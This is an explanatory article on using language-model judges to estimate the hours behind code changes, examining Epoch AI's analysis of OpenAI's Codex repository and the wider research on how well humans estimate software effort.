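# Model-judged effort estimates as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

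## What is being estimated, and what it is meant to show

Model-judged effort estimation is a way of measuring programming work. Researchers give a language model a finished piece of code and ask how many hours a skilled engineer would have needed to write it without AI. They add up the answers for each person each day and track the totals over time. Some readers take rising totals among engineers who build AI systems as a sign that AI is speeding up its own development.

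In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company changes a training program so that it resumes by itself after a machine fails, instead of having to be restarted by hand. The change runs to about 900 lines in 14 files, and a third of the lines are tests. The engineer writes it in six hours with a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code on its own. Months later, a researcher gives the change to a language model, which estimates that the work would have taken 30 hours without AI. Even if that estimate is exactly right, it could be badly wrong to infer that AI has made the engineer five times as productive and that the company's research now moves five times as fast.

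### The quantities involved

A *commit* is a saved set of changes to a program's code, with an author and a date. A *pull request* is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a shared codebase. Many studies score work one pull request at a time. The engineer's Tuesday work consists of three commits, submitted as one pull request.

The *model judge* is the language model that supplies the estimate. Its estimates are in *judged hours*, the hours one experienced engineer would need without AI. They depend heavily on how researchers word the question. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tells its judges to assume a competent engineer who already knows the codebase and works alone with an editor, a compiler, documentation and a web browser. The estimate includes design, writing, testing and debugging, but not meetings or waiting for review. It must cover exactly the change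 that went into the codebase, even if an engineer working by hand would have done less.

Judged hours are an estimate of *unaided time*, the time the work would have taken without AI. Nobody can observe unaided time for work that was done with AI. They can observe only *recorded time*, the working time logged during the work by timer, timesheet or screen recording, which shows how long the work took with AI's help. For work done without AI, recorded time equals unaided time apart from logging errors, which makes such work valuable for testing a judge.

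The *time savings factor* is the judged hours divided by the hours people actually spent on the same work with AI. In the invented case it is 30 divided by 6, or 5. The ratio comes from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), in which the company's model Claude estimated both the time with AI and the time without it across 100,000 conversations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then applied the idea to coding. It scored 5,305 transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and found factors between about 1.5 and 13.

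*Uplift* is how many times more valuable work a person gets done with AI than without it. It differs from the time savings factor, and METR warns that people probably do not create ten times as much value even where that factor is ten. Other writers use the word more loosely. After Anthropic reported that staff put their productivity gain from one model at about fourfold, Redwood Research pointed out in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that such a figure could mean several things. It could mean how much slower last week's work would have gone without AI, or how much faster everyone would have to work without AI for the company to do equally well, and these two numbers can differ greatly.

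Finally, *research acceleration* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period, so its value depends on the period chosen. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The measure of progress varies too. For a forecasting survey, METR (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as two years bringing as large a relative increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as an earlier six years did.

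### From a code change to the pace of research

The inference has five steps: a code change, judged hours, judged hours per person per day, uplift, and research acceleration. Each adds an assumption.

Estimating effort from a code change assumes that merged code is a fair record of what somebody did. The engineer may have spent Monday reading about machine failures and throwing away a first design, and the repository (the stored codebase with its history) may contain no trace of that work. A change can also include code that nobody wrote in that repository, such as a component that the team developed elsewhere and copied in.

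Measuring a code change in hours assumes that the model's estimate is close to the time the work would have taken without AI. The advantage over counting lines is that a model that examines the change can, in principle, recognise when a large change took little work. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer*, a vendor's account of its own system, notes that a mechanical reorganisation of code can touch thousands of lines in an afternoon. But the model estimates the time for a generic experienced engineer, and real engineers tend to work on what they know best. METR gives this as one reason why its own staff would have finished sooner than the model estimated.

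Adding the hours up by person and day assumes that commits show who did the work and when. Epoch AI splits a pull request's judged hours evenly over its *contributor-days*, each of which is one calendar day on which one person's commits appear. If an engineer designs a 30-hour pull request on Monday but commits only on Tuesday, Tuesday gets all 30 hours. With this method, Epoch AI found that 8% of contributor-days among the core contributors to OpenAI's Codex repository held more than 24 judged hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

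Inferring uplift from judged hours assumes that, without AI, the person would have done the same work by hand, or other work worth as much per hour. Suppose that without the agent the engineer would have spent four hours on a script that only sends an alert when the program stops. The automatic version is better, but perhaps not by 26 hours' worth. Doing different work because AI has made it faster is called *task substitution*. METR (2026) argues that for people who divide their time well, the time saved on their old tasks understates the gain in value, and the time saved on the tasks they now choose overstates it. Judged hours describe the tasks people now choose, so Epoch AI calls its figures only an upper bound on time saved. Coding is also only part of most jobs. In one of METR's examples, a researcher who codes for half the day with a factor of 4 and spends the other half in meetings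 has an overall factor of 2.5.

The last step, to research acceleration, assumes that engineering output limits progress, or at least that one knows how strongly it affects progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research, which it defines as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing which ideas to try next. Experiments also need computing power, which faster coding does not supply. METR researcher Kwa (2026) worked through this part of the calculation, starting from lines of code instead of judged hours. Anthropic had reported eight times as much merged code per person per day. Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old, and arrived at about 2.8 times the output per researcher. Kwa then used an outside guess at how much computing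 power matters to estimate that research and development was about 1.8 times faster.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Even if the model's estimates perfectly matched the hours the work would take without AI, we still wouldn't know whether the work was worth doing or whether it advanced research.

### A level, a trend or a ratio

People put judged hours to three uses, and evidence that supports one of them can be worthless for another.

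The estimate can be read as a level, meaning the amount of work done in a day, such as 30 hours on a particular Tuesday. A claim about a level depends on the judge's scale. Epoch AI's 24-hour threshold is a level, chosen because no engineer could do more than 24 hours of work in a day, even without sleeping. If the judge's estimates are twice too high, a day of work that would take 13 hours without AI is judged to be 26 and crosses the threshold. Defending a level requires timed records of people doing similar work without AI, and a check that the judge's estimates match those times on average.

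A trend compares judged hours with earlier judged hours. Suppose a team's average rises from 10 per contributor-day to 30. If the judge doubles every estimate, the true rise is from 5 to 15, which is still a tripling. But this only works if the judge's error stays the same throughout the period. If coding agents write longer code than people do for the same function, and the judge gives more hours to longer code, part of the tripling comes from the change in style. The evidence needed to show that the error is the same on old and new work is hard to get, because most of the new work was done with AI, and nobody can observe how long it would have taken without it.

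The time savings factor, which is the ratio of estimated effort to time spent, is affected by errors in both the judge's scale and the measured time. METR measured time spent by counting ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message to the agent, so an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would not be counted. If the engineer in the invented case spent two such hours on top of the six, the factor would fall from 5 to 3.75. A time savings factor therefore requires both a judge with the right scale and a good record of time worked with AI. Commit histories contain no such record, so the Codex data can support a level or a trend but not a time savings factor.

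### Log correlation and errors of a factor of two

Studies of the accuracy of these estimates often use two figures. An error of at most "a factor of two" means that the estimate is between half and double the actual time. With an error of that size at most, a task judged to take 30 hours actually takes between 15 and 60. The *log correlation* is the correlation between the logarithms of estimated and actual hours, and its best possible value is 1. Researchers take logarithms because tasks range from minutes to weeks. On a logarithmic scale, guessing 2 hours for a 1-hour task is as large an error as guessing 20 for a 10-hour task, and a few very long tasks do not dominate the result.

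Here are three invented judges, each estimating the same four tasks. None is ever wrong by more than a factor of two.

| Recorded time (hours) | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Total: 15 | 30 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Log correlation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Judge A's estimates are always double the true effort. Their log correlation with the true values is perfect, because doubling adds the same constant to every logarithm, which doesn't affect correlation. But their total is twice too high, so they can be used to measure a trend but not a level. Judge B's estimates are also always off by a factor of two, but some are too high and others too low. Their log correlation is much lower, but their total is exactly right because the errors happen to cancel.

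Judge C shows *compression*, the tendency to estimate short tasks too long and long tasks too short. Its log correlation is also perfect, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep it is. But when recorded time rises eightfold, from 1 hour to 8, Judge C's estimates rise less than threefold, so this judge would miss most of the growth if a team's tasks became eight times longer. A high log correlation is good evidence that a judge ranks tasks correctly, weaker evidence that its estimates are in the right proportions, and no evidence that their total is right.

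METR reports that its own judge's estimates had a log correlation of 0.83 with 34 time estimates by its staff, and a typical error of a factor of two to three. With an error of a factor of three, a judged 30 hours could mean anything from 10 to 90. The staff figures were also estimates of how long the work would have taken, since nobody had timed it.

### Why researchers use the method

Other evidence also has gaps. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the existing data are mainly benchmark scores, which may not reflect how far AI has automated research in practice. Trials that compare work with and without AI are closer to practice, but they have become hard to run because many developers now decline to work without AI (METR, 2026).

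Estimating effort with a model judge requires no volunteers. Coding agents already produce transcripts and repositories already keep commits, so the only new cost is running the model. The method can also be applied to past work. Epoch AI scored 7,524 pull requests from about 500 accounts, going back to April 2025. Measuring the same work with timers would have required recruiting all those people before they began.

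## Making the estimate: the hours in OpenAI's Codex repository

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and its code is in a public GitHub repository. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many hours it would take, without AI, to do the work that the repository's core contributors were merging each day. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (31 July 2026), presented the result as a sign of AI uplift. The procedure is adapted from METR's and needs only public data, so anyone could repeat it on another repository. Other researchers have made different choices at nearly every step.

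The data run from mid-April 2025, when the repository opened, to mid-June 2026. Epoch AI collected 7,524 merged pull requests from 497 accounts, then focused on 41 people whom GitHub labels as collaborators with write access. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each estimated the hours for every pull request, and Epoch AI took the median. It divided those hours equally among the pull request's contributor-days, then added up each person's hours for each calendar day in Pacific time. It sorted these daily totals into five bands: under 6 hours, 6 to 12, 12 to 24, 24 to 48, and 48 or more.

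Suppose the three judges estimate 20, 30 and 50 hours for the change that makes a training program restart by itself. The median is 30. The change's three commits are all dated Tuesday, so Tuesday gets 30 hours and falls in the 24-to-48-hour band. If one commit were dated Monday instead, with the same code and estimates, Monday and Tuesday would get 15 hours each, and neither day would look impossible for a person working alone.

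### The unit of work

OpenAI's team squashes each pull request into one commit on the main branch, which makes the net change easy to extract. If an engineer writes a function on Monday and replaces it on Wednesday, before the merge, only Wednesday's version counts.

Scoring each commit separately would count both versions, because the judge would not be shown whether the next commit undid the one it was scoring. It would, however, remove the need to split hours between days, since each commit has its own date. Wright and Ziegler (2019) scored single commits in *The standard coder*. They trained a statistical model on changes to open-source projects and expressed effort in "standard coding hours", the time a typical developer would need. In one of their examples, a commit that deletes two lines and adds eight was estimated at 0.123 hours, or about seven minutes.

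METR and Cognition score whole sessions with a coding agent, including work that never becomes code, such as diagnosing a bug or looking for security holes. In Cognition's evaluation set, 63 of 233 sessions produced no pull request, and Epoch AI's method would have given them no hours. But scoring sessions can also overcount, because the judge in METR (2026) read each transcript in isolation and could credit work that a later session undid. A merged pull request at least shows that the team accepted the result.

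A single request to an agent is a still smaller unit. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimated how long an experienced person would need to do what Codex users asked for. The share of individual users who made at least one request estimated to need more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These estimates help show what people hand over to agents, but a request is not yet a finished piece of work.

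### What the judges read

Epoch AI's judges read the pull request's title and description, the number of lines changed in each file, the commit messages, and a sample of the changed code spread evenly over the files. They don't see the engineer's conversation with the agent, which the repository doesn't contain.

METR did have the conversations. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent had done while keeping the code changes, and GPT-5 made the estimate from the shortened version. Cognition found that an estimator that read only the agent's edits did worse than one that read the whole session. This would be expected if much of the effort goes into finding out what to change, since a two-line fix can follow hours of investigation that the edits don't show.

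Transcripts can also be misleading, because agents take detours that a person would not. Cognition therefore tells its estimator to reason about the path a human would have taken, and METR tells its judge to ignore time spent on trivial bugs that the agent introduced. Epoch AI's judges don't see most of these detours.

Epoch AI checked its set-up on 20 randomly selected pull requests. Letting the models think for longer changed the median estimate by 10.1% and moved one pull request into a different band, from 5.5 hours to 6.0. When Epoch AI also gave the models file-reading tools and the full code change instead of a sample, the median difference from longer thinking alone was 0%. Sampling the code therefore seems to make little difference to the estimates for ordinary pull requests. But the 20 probably include few of the very large changes that push a day's estimated total past 24 hours,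 and sampling omits the most code from those. The tests also measure only stability, so a model that is wrong by a factor of two could still be wrong by that factor after thinking for longer.

### The imagined engineer

Epoch AI asks the judge to imagine an engineer who already knows the codebase. The estimate must include time for understanding the relevant code but not for learning the codebase, and the judge must decide how to separate the two. Epoch AI also warns the judge that line counts are a weak signal, since 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day. The judge must first work through the steps the engineer would take, then give one figure for the whole task, because adding up the steps could count overlapping work twice.

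METR similarly imagines an experienced engineer with full context. Cognition changes how well the imagined engineer knows the system depending on the session. If the user asked how part of the system works, the estimate includes time to explore it. Otherwise, the engineer knows the general architecture but not every function. Cognition always assumes the engineer has the skills the task demands, even if the user did not, which lowers the estimates for people working outside their field.

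These choices can raise or lower all the estimates at once. Cognition notes that the same task can take minutes or a day depending on how well someone knows the code. An engineer who knows the codebase is a sensible comparison for 41 core contributors. For newcomers, the same prompt would underestimate how long the work would have taken.

### What to leave out

Epoch AI removed six pull requests, using a fixed rule based on their titles. Some were imports, such as the first version of Codex in the programming language Rust, which the team had developed elsewhere and added in a single commit. Others re-applied code that the team had merged earlier and then withdrawn. A judge that receives one pull request at a time has no information about whether the code came from elsewhere or was covered by an earlier estimate. Removing the six did not change the trend.

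This rule would miss an import with an ordinary title. The method counts days above a threshold, so an import that arrives in one commit can add only one day, however large it is. One extra day has little effect on a count of several hundred, but a large effect in a quarter with only two such days.

The estimate includes generated files, but under the prompt they count only for the small amount of time a person would need to produce them, for instance by running the program that writes them. Wright and Ziegler filtered out generated code and third-party libraries before making their estimates. A model judge can recognise cases that no filtering rule covers, but it may also overlook them, whereas a filter applies the same rule to every file.

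Long-winded output is harder to account for. When an agent writes a long design document, METR's instructions count only the time needed to arrive at the design. Epoch AI's judged hours include any documentation or tests that agents added but an engineer working by hand would have skipped.

### Assigning hours to days

The claim that some days exceed human capacity depends as much on when work is committed as on the estimates. Suppose an engineer without AI spends five eight-hour days on a feature and commits everything on Friday. Even if the judge correctly estimates 40 hours, the method assigns them all to Friday, which looks impossible, and the other four days are missing from the data. If the engineer had committed every evening, the method would have shown five ordinary days.

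Commit timestamps may undercount working days even when an engineer commits daily. Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, stores two dates for each commit. Microsoft's documentation describes the author date as when someone originally made the commit, and the commit date as when it was applied to the branch. Developers often *rebase* their work, replaying their commits on top of a newer version of the code. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) explains that each rebase keeps the author dates but resets the commit dates to the time of the rebase. An engineer who commits every evening and rebases on Friday therefore has five author dates but only one commit date. Epoch AI says it inferred working days from "branch-commit timestamps" but doesn't specify which date it used.

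Author dates would be the better choice, but developers can also use rebasing to reorder commits or squash several into one. Bird, Rigby and colleagues (2009) warned in *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* that the resulting history may not reflect what actually happened. Plainly faulty dates are a smaller worry. Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021), in *Escaping the Time Pit*, searched about 23 million commits and found some 18,000, less than 0.1%, that were dated earlier than the commit they built on. A program can detect those errors, but it can't detect that work in a commit correctly dated Friday was done on Monday.

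Dividing the hours equally between days can also hide a day when an engineer produced more work than a person could do in a day without AI. Suppose an engineer merges work judged to take 30 hours, having done nearly all of it with an agent on Tuesday and only fixed a typo on Thursday. Each day would be assigned 15 hours. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no ground truth for checking the division.

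Using weekly totals instead would remove the problem of the Friday commit, because it wouldn't matter which day of the week the hours were assigned to. Another option is a model like Wright and Ziegler's, which uses the pattern of each developer's past commits to estimate the probability that the person was coding in any given minute. In simulations with at least 100 commits, the correlation between the model's estimates and the true coding time was about 0.7. Such a model could spread a pull request's hours over the days when its author was probably working, though someone would have to check that it still works when agents make many of the commits.

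### The results by quarter

The percentages below are Epoch AI's, with 90% intervals in brackets. The third column converts the shares in the fourth column back into days.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days at 24 judged hours or more | Share at 24 judged hours or more | Share at 12 judged hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 (partial) | 101 | 2 | 2.0% (0.7–5.8) | 14.9% (10.0–21.6) |
| 2025 Q3 | 422 | 3 | 0.7% (0.3–1.8) | 7.1% (5.3–9.5) |
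| 2025 Q4 | 578 | 6 | 1.0% (0.5–2.0) | 7.3% (5.7–9.2) |
| 2026 Q1 | 913 | 47 | 5.1% (4.1–6.5) | 18.0% (16.0–20.1) |
| 2026 Q2 (partial) | 844 | 69 | 8.2% (6.8–9.9) | 25.1% (22.7–27.7) |

Epoch AI's headline figure, a rise from 2.0% to 8.2%, compares the table's first and last rows. The 2.0% reflects only two qualifying days, and the share was just 0.7% the next quarter. The second half of 2025 is a more reliable starting point, with nine qualifying days in 1,000. From there, the rise is about ninefold instead of fourfold. Both shares in the table fell after the first quarter, stayed low for the rest of 2025, and rose sharply in 2026.

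The rise in 2026 is hard to attribute to chance, because the lower end of the last interval, 6.8%, is above the upper end of every interval for 2025. However, the intervals treat contributor-days as independent observations, which they are not. One large pull request can raise the figures for several days, and one person who runs many agents can supply a large share of the total. Among the seven staff members METR studied, the one with the highest time savings factor had at least 2.3 main agents running on average, and nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. If the Codex contributors differ as much, the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows. The group of contributors may also have changed. Contributor-days doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI warns that it may have misclassified people whose status in the repository changed.

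Commit habits in late 2025 seldom produced days with more than 24 estimated hours of work. For commit dates alone to explain the rise, people would have had to start saving up more work before committing it, or pull requests would have had to get larger. Agents could plausibly cause both. An engineer who receives a finished feature from an agent may commit it all at once, rather than in pieces over a week as they would have when writing it by hand.

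### Where the threshold falls

The 24-hour threshold is measured in judged hours, so its meaning depends on how accurate the judges' estimates are. If the estimates are double the true hours, the 8.2% of days judged at 24 hours or more contain at least 12 hours of unaided work. Twelve hours is a long but possible day, and only days judged at 48 hours or more would be impossible for one person. If the estimates are half the true hours, every day judged at 12 hours or more contains at least 24 hours of work, and the share of impossible days is 25.1%.

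Errors of this size are plausible in either direction. METR's judge usually gave longer times than METR's staff did, while Cognition had to roughly double its model's raw estimates to match those of its users. Epoch AI's three judges rank pull requests almost identically, but on the median pull request the highest estimate is 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also points out that METR's validation does not apply to Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch AI's judges read code changes rather than transcripts.

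The scale of the estimates also affects the apparent growth. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of days judged at 12 hours or more grew about 3.5-fold, and the share at 24 or more grew about ninefold. If the judge's estimates are always double the true hours, a 24-hour threshold counts days with 12 or more hours of work. Average judged hours would still rise by the right proportion, but the share of days above a fixed threshold would not. Reports of such a share should therefore give it at several thresholds.

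More than 24 hours of work in a day is physically possible with AI, because agents can work in parallel. OpenAI (2026) reported that by June 2026 the top 1% of its own daily Codex users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. An hour of an agent's running time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of an engineer's time, so this figure cannot confirm the judges' estimates.

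### The missing baseline and the upper bound

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, the month the repository opened. Contributors could use coding agents from the start, and by 2026 nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, according to Johnston and colleagues. The table therefore compares work done with newer AI tools to work done with older ones, and its starting point already reflects any time the tools of early 2025 saved.

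Because the repository has no earlier period, Epoch AI also can't test the procedure on years when nobody had AI. A project with a longer history could allow that test. Any day above 24 hours in those years would have to come from misleading dates or an inflated estimate, so the number of such days would show how often the method goes wrong.

Epoch AI says its results are consistent with growing uplift but fall short of causal evidence. The implied saving is only an upper bound, because some of the code might have been too much work to write by hand at all. Epoch AI refers readers to METR on this problem, known as task substitution. Epoch AI also says that longer or more complex contributions are not necessarily more valuable.

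The bound holds only if the judges' estimates are not too low. If the estimates are half what they should be, the time saved could exceed the bound, even after allowing for features that nobody would have written by hand. The bound also covers only merged code, so it leaves out any time saved when an agent traces a fault and the engineer concludes that nothing needs to change.

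## What research on human effort estimates has found

Researchers studied how people estimate programming work long before language models could make such estimates, and their findings matter for model judges in two ways. First, tests of a judge often compare its estimates with people's, because few tasks come with a timed record. METR, for example, used 34 estimates by its staff. If the people were wrong, a judge that agrees with them is wrong too. Second, language models learn from people's writing, including plans and price quotes that state how long work should take, so a model may have picked up people's estimating habits along with their knowledge.

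Nearly all of this research is about forecasts, which people make before the work begins. A model judge estimates effort afterwards, when it can read the finished code. Some human errors should appear in both situations, while others come from not knowing how the work will go.

### Overruns and the planning fallacy

Software projects usually take more work than people forecast. *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys from six Western countries and found that 60% to 80% of projects exceeded their budget or schedule, with an average overrun in cost or effort of 30% to 40%. The Standish Group, a consultancy, had reported a much larger average overrun of 89% in its 1994 *Chaos Report*. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (Jørgensen and Moløkken) gives that figure as 189%, which would match if it means the total cost as a percentage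 of the estimate. Standish refused to disclose how it had picked its projects, and its questionnaire seemed to count projects that finished early as having an overrun of less than 20%. None of the other surveys used a random sample, and at best about half of the people approached replied.

The *planning fallacy* is people's tendency to be optimistic about their own work even when they know that similar work ran late before. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) describes a study of Canadians who expected a tax refund. They predicted that they would send in their forms a month before the deadline, but on average they did so two weeks before it, about the same as in earlier years. One explanation is that people who estimate their own work imagine the steps of doing it, while people who estimate somebody else's think more about how long similar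 work has taken. A model judge always estimates somebody else's work, but Epoch AI's prompt tells it to work through the engineer's steps first, which is closer to how people think about their own work.

Optimism is less general than these examples suggest. Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen reviewed research on time predictions from many fields in *From Origami to Software Development* (2012). Their later *Time Predictions* (2018) summarises the review as finding that the average prediction was off by 20% to 30%, with no general tendency to be too low or too high. Even in software, forecasts for small tasks were about right or too high. The two researchers found the expected optimism only for projects of at least 100 hours, where the median overrun was about 20%. Most pull requests are much smaller than that, so a model that estimated exactly as people do would not necessarily underestimate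 them.

Overruns also depend on which projects go ahead. An article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers, attributes much of the overrun in contract work to clients who choose on price and so tend to pick a bid that underestimates the work. In-house projects show no such tendency. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite 31 large road projects in Norway that on average matched their budgets at the start of work, but cost 53% more than the early figures parliament saw when it approved them. A model judge's estimates aren't bids, so they should show this optimism only if the model learned it from people's bids.

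Formal estimation models, many of which calculate effort from the size of the software, do not reliably do better than experts. Jørgensen found 15 studies that compared the two. Experts did better in five, models did better in five, and five found no difference. Experts did better in the experiments where the formal model had not been adjusted to the organisation. The formal models did at least as well in experiments where they had local data and the experts lacked relevant knowledge. Jørgensen's later *Estimation of Software Development Work Effort* (2007) counted experts as more accurate on average in ten of 16 studies. In at least five of the earlier 15, the experts estimated projects that were already finished, as a model judge does, and they did better than the formal models in four of those five. This is some support for estimating effort by judgement instead of by formula, although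 a model judge may know less about the organisation than an expert who works there.

### Short tasks and long tasks

In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's review, people tended to overestimate small software tasks and underestimate large projects, which looks like compression. The Shape of Code's blog post *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024) describes the opposite pattern in companies' internal task records, where people underestimated short tasks and overestimated long ones. Both patterns can come from how researchers sort the tasks.

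People can appear to underestimate or overestimate large tasks depending on whether researchers measure task size by actual time or by forecast. Suppose ten engineers do the same job and each forecasts 10 hours, but some have good luck and take 7 hours and others have bad luck and take 15. A researcher who sorts the jobs by actual time will find that people underestimated the "long" ones and overestimated the "short" ones. If everyone instead takes exactly 10 hours but the forecasts range from 7 to 15, a researcher who sorts by forecast will find the reverse, although the job was the same size every time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a comparison of 13 studies that fits this explanation. All seven studies that sorted by actual time or cost found that people underestimated large tasks more than small ones. The studies that sorted by forecast found little or no underestimation of large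 tasks.

Experiments avoid the problem, because the experimenter sets the size of the task. In one, people predicted how long they would need to count the sheets in a stack of paper, and they were more optimistic about thick stacks than thin ones. In another, people watched a circle on a screen and then tried to reproduce its duration. They made an 847-millisecond interval too short when it was the longest in the set, and too long a week later, when it was the shortest. Compression therefore seems to be real, at least for small tasks, but what counts as "long" depends on the other tasks in the set. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen add that staying close to the middle is sensible when an estimator is very unsure and can make estimates more accurate on average.

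The sorting problem also affects tests of a model judge. One person's recorded time includes luck that no judge could predict. If researchers sort their test tasks by recorded time, even a judge with no compression will seem to have some.

### Anchors

*Anchoring* means that a number people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which software professionals estimated how many hours a task would take after learning how long the customer expected it to take. They were told to disregard the customer's expectation. The median estimate was 160 hours in a control group that heard no number, 300 in the group that heard 800, 100 in the group that heard 40, and 60 in the group that heard 4, even though 4 hours was implausibly low.

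Jørgensen reports a similar experiment with Dag Sjøberg, in which professionals knew that the customer had no idea of realistic costs. The customer's figure still strongly affected their estimates, and they greatly underestimated its effect. Jorge Aranda, in a master's thesis supervised by Steve Easterbrook, also found that anchors changed software estimates and that estimators were overconfident in their own figures. Training partly reduces the effect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018), anchors shifted estimates by about 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.72 among developers who had attended a workshop on such biases.

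Anchors may have less effect when the estimate is part of a real job. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) describes a field experiment in which Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies to estimate the same five projects. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that anchors had a somewhat weaker effect in a field experiment of this kind than in the laboratory. A short deadline had the strongest effect. Companies that read that the work should take three weeks estimated fewer hours, even though a rushed project needs more people and therefore more coordination.

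Wording can shift estimates, as numbers can. Professionals gave much lower estimates for a task labelled "minor extension" than for the same task labelled "new functionality". In another experiment, developers' median estimate for a program was 66 hours when the description was short, and 90 hours when it also included a long paragraph about the client's dating business. The field experiment found no such effect of length. Epoch AI's judges read each pull request's title and description, where an engineer may call a change a small fix or an agent may write a page about it. Only experiments on models can show whether such wording changes their estimates.

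An estimator's own previous answer can also be an anchor. In one of Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's experiments, professionals who had just estimated a large task gave a median of 195 hours for a medium-sized one, while those who had just estimated a small task gave a median of 95 hours. This can't affect a model that scores each pull request in a fresh conversation, but it can affect staff who estimate a list of tasks to help test the model, so each of them should get the tasks in a different random order.

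### The same person, the same task, twice

A person's estimates for the same task also vary over time, even when nothing relevant has changed. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) paid seven experienced professionals to estimate 60 software tasks in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, in different sessions. On average, the higher of a person's two estimates for the same task exceeded the lower by 71%, and the median difference was 50%. The specifications contained less irrelevant information than usual, so Grimstad and Jørgensen think inconsistency may be even greater in practice.

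The paper includes all the estimates for the six repeated tasks, so the hours can be examined as totals instead of single figures.

| Professional | First estimates, total hours | Second estimates, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 120 |
| 2 | 34 | 47 |
| 3 | 23 | 33 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 |
| 5 | 112 | 72 |
| 6 | 65 | 80 |
| 7 | 49 | 36 |
| All seven | 411 | 416 |

A person's two totals differ by 36% at the median, compared with 50% for single tasks. The two totals for the whole group differ by only about 1%. Random errors largely cancel when researchers add up many estimates, but lasting differences between estimators remain. Professional 1 gave roughly four times as many hours as professional 3 on both occasions. If either were the only judge in a large study, the total might be quite stable, but its level would depend heavily on which one the researchers had picked.

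Across the 42 pairs of estimates, the log correlation is about 0.83, the same figure METR reported for its judge and its staff. By this measure, METR's judge agreed with the staff about as well as these professionals agreed with themselves. The comparison is rough, because log correlation also depends on how much the tasks vary in length. But because human estimates are inconsistent, even an excellent judge would not reach 1.0 against them. If each estimate is the truth plus an independent random error on a logarithmic scale, a perfect judge would have a log correlation of about 0.91 (the square root of 0.83) with a single set of such estimates.

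Averaging the estimates of several people reduces this noise. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a review in which combined predictions were more accurate in all 30 settings studied, by 12.5% on average. They also asked 12 students to guess the height of the Royal Palace in Oslo. The guesses ranged from 10 to 370 metres, but the median of 26.5 metres was closer to the true height of 25 metres than any single guess. According to Jørgensen, three to five experts with different backgrounds often provide most of the benefit.

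The benefit of combining estimates depends on the estimators making different mistakes. Epoch AI's median of three models gives some protection if one model's estimates are unusually high or low. But the three models rank pull requests almost identically, so they may well make the same mistakes about which changes were difficult, and a median cannot correct those.

### Which engineer?

A judge's estimate of the hours "one experienced engineer" would need depends on which engineer it assumes, because programmers differ greatly in speed. The most famous figure comes from a 1968 experiment by Sackman and colleagues, in which the slowest programmer took up to 28 times as long as the fastest. Prechelt (1999) rejected that figure as incorrect in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* and analysed a much larger collection of working times.

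The original experiment mixed several differences together. Dickey pointed out in *Programmer variability* that only eight of the 12 programmers already knew JTS, the ALGOL-type language most of them used, and that the analysis combined results in JTS with results in machine language. One group also had 4.6 times as much experience with time-sharing, the new way of using computers that the experiment was testing. The Shape of Code adds that much of the gap came from the techniques people used, not from the people themselves.

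More careful comparisons still show large differences between programmers. The Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) uses data from a later experiment by Prechelt, in which the slowest Java programmer took 63 hours and the fastest took 3.8, a ratio of 17. These extremes exaggerate the usual difference, since the middle half took between 7.25 and 18.5 hours, a ratio of 2.55. The 90th percentile time was 3.7 times the median. The Third Bit concludes that good programmers are about four times as productive as average ones, but this ratio compares slow programmers with average ones, because a higher percentile means a longer working time.

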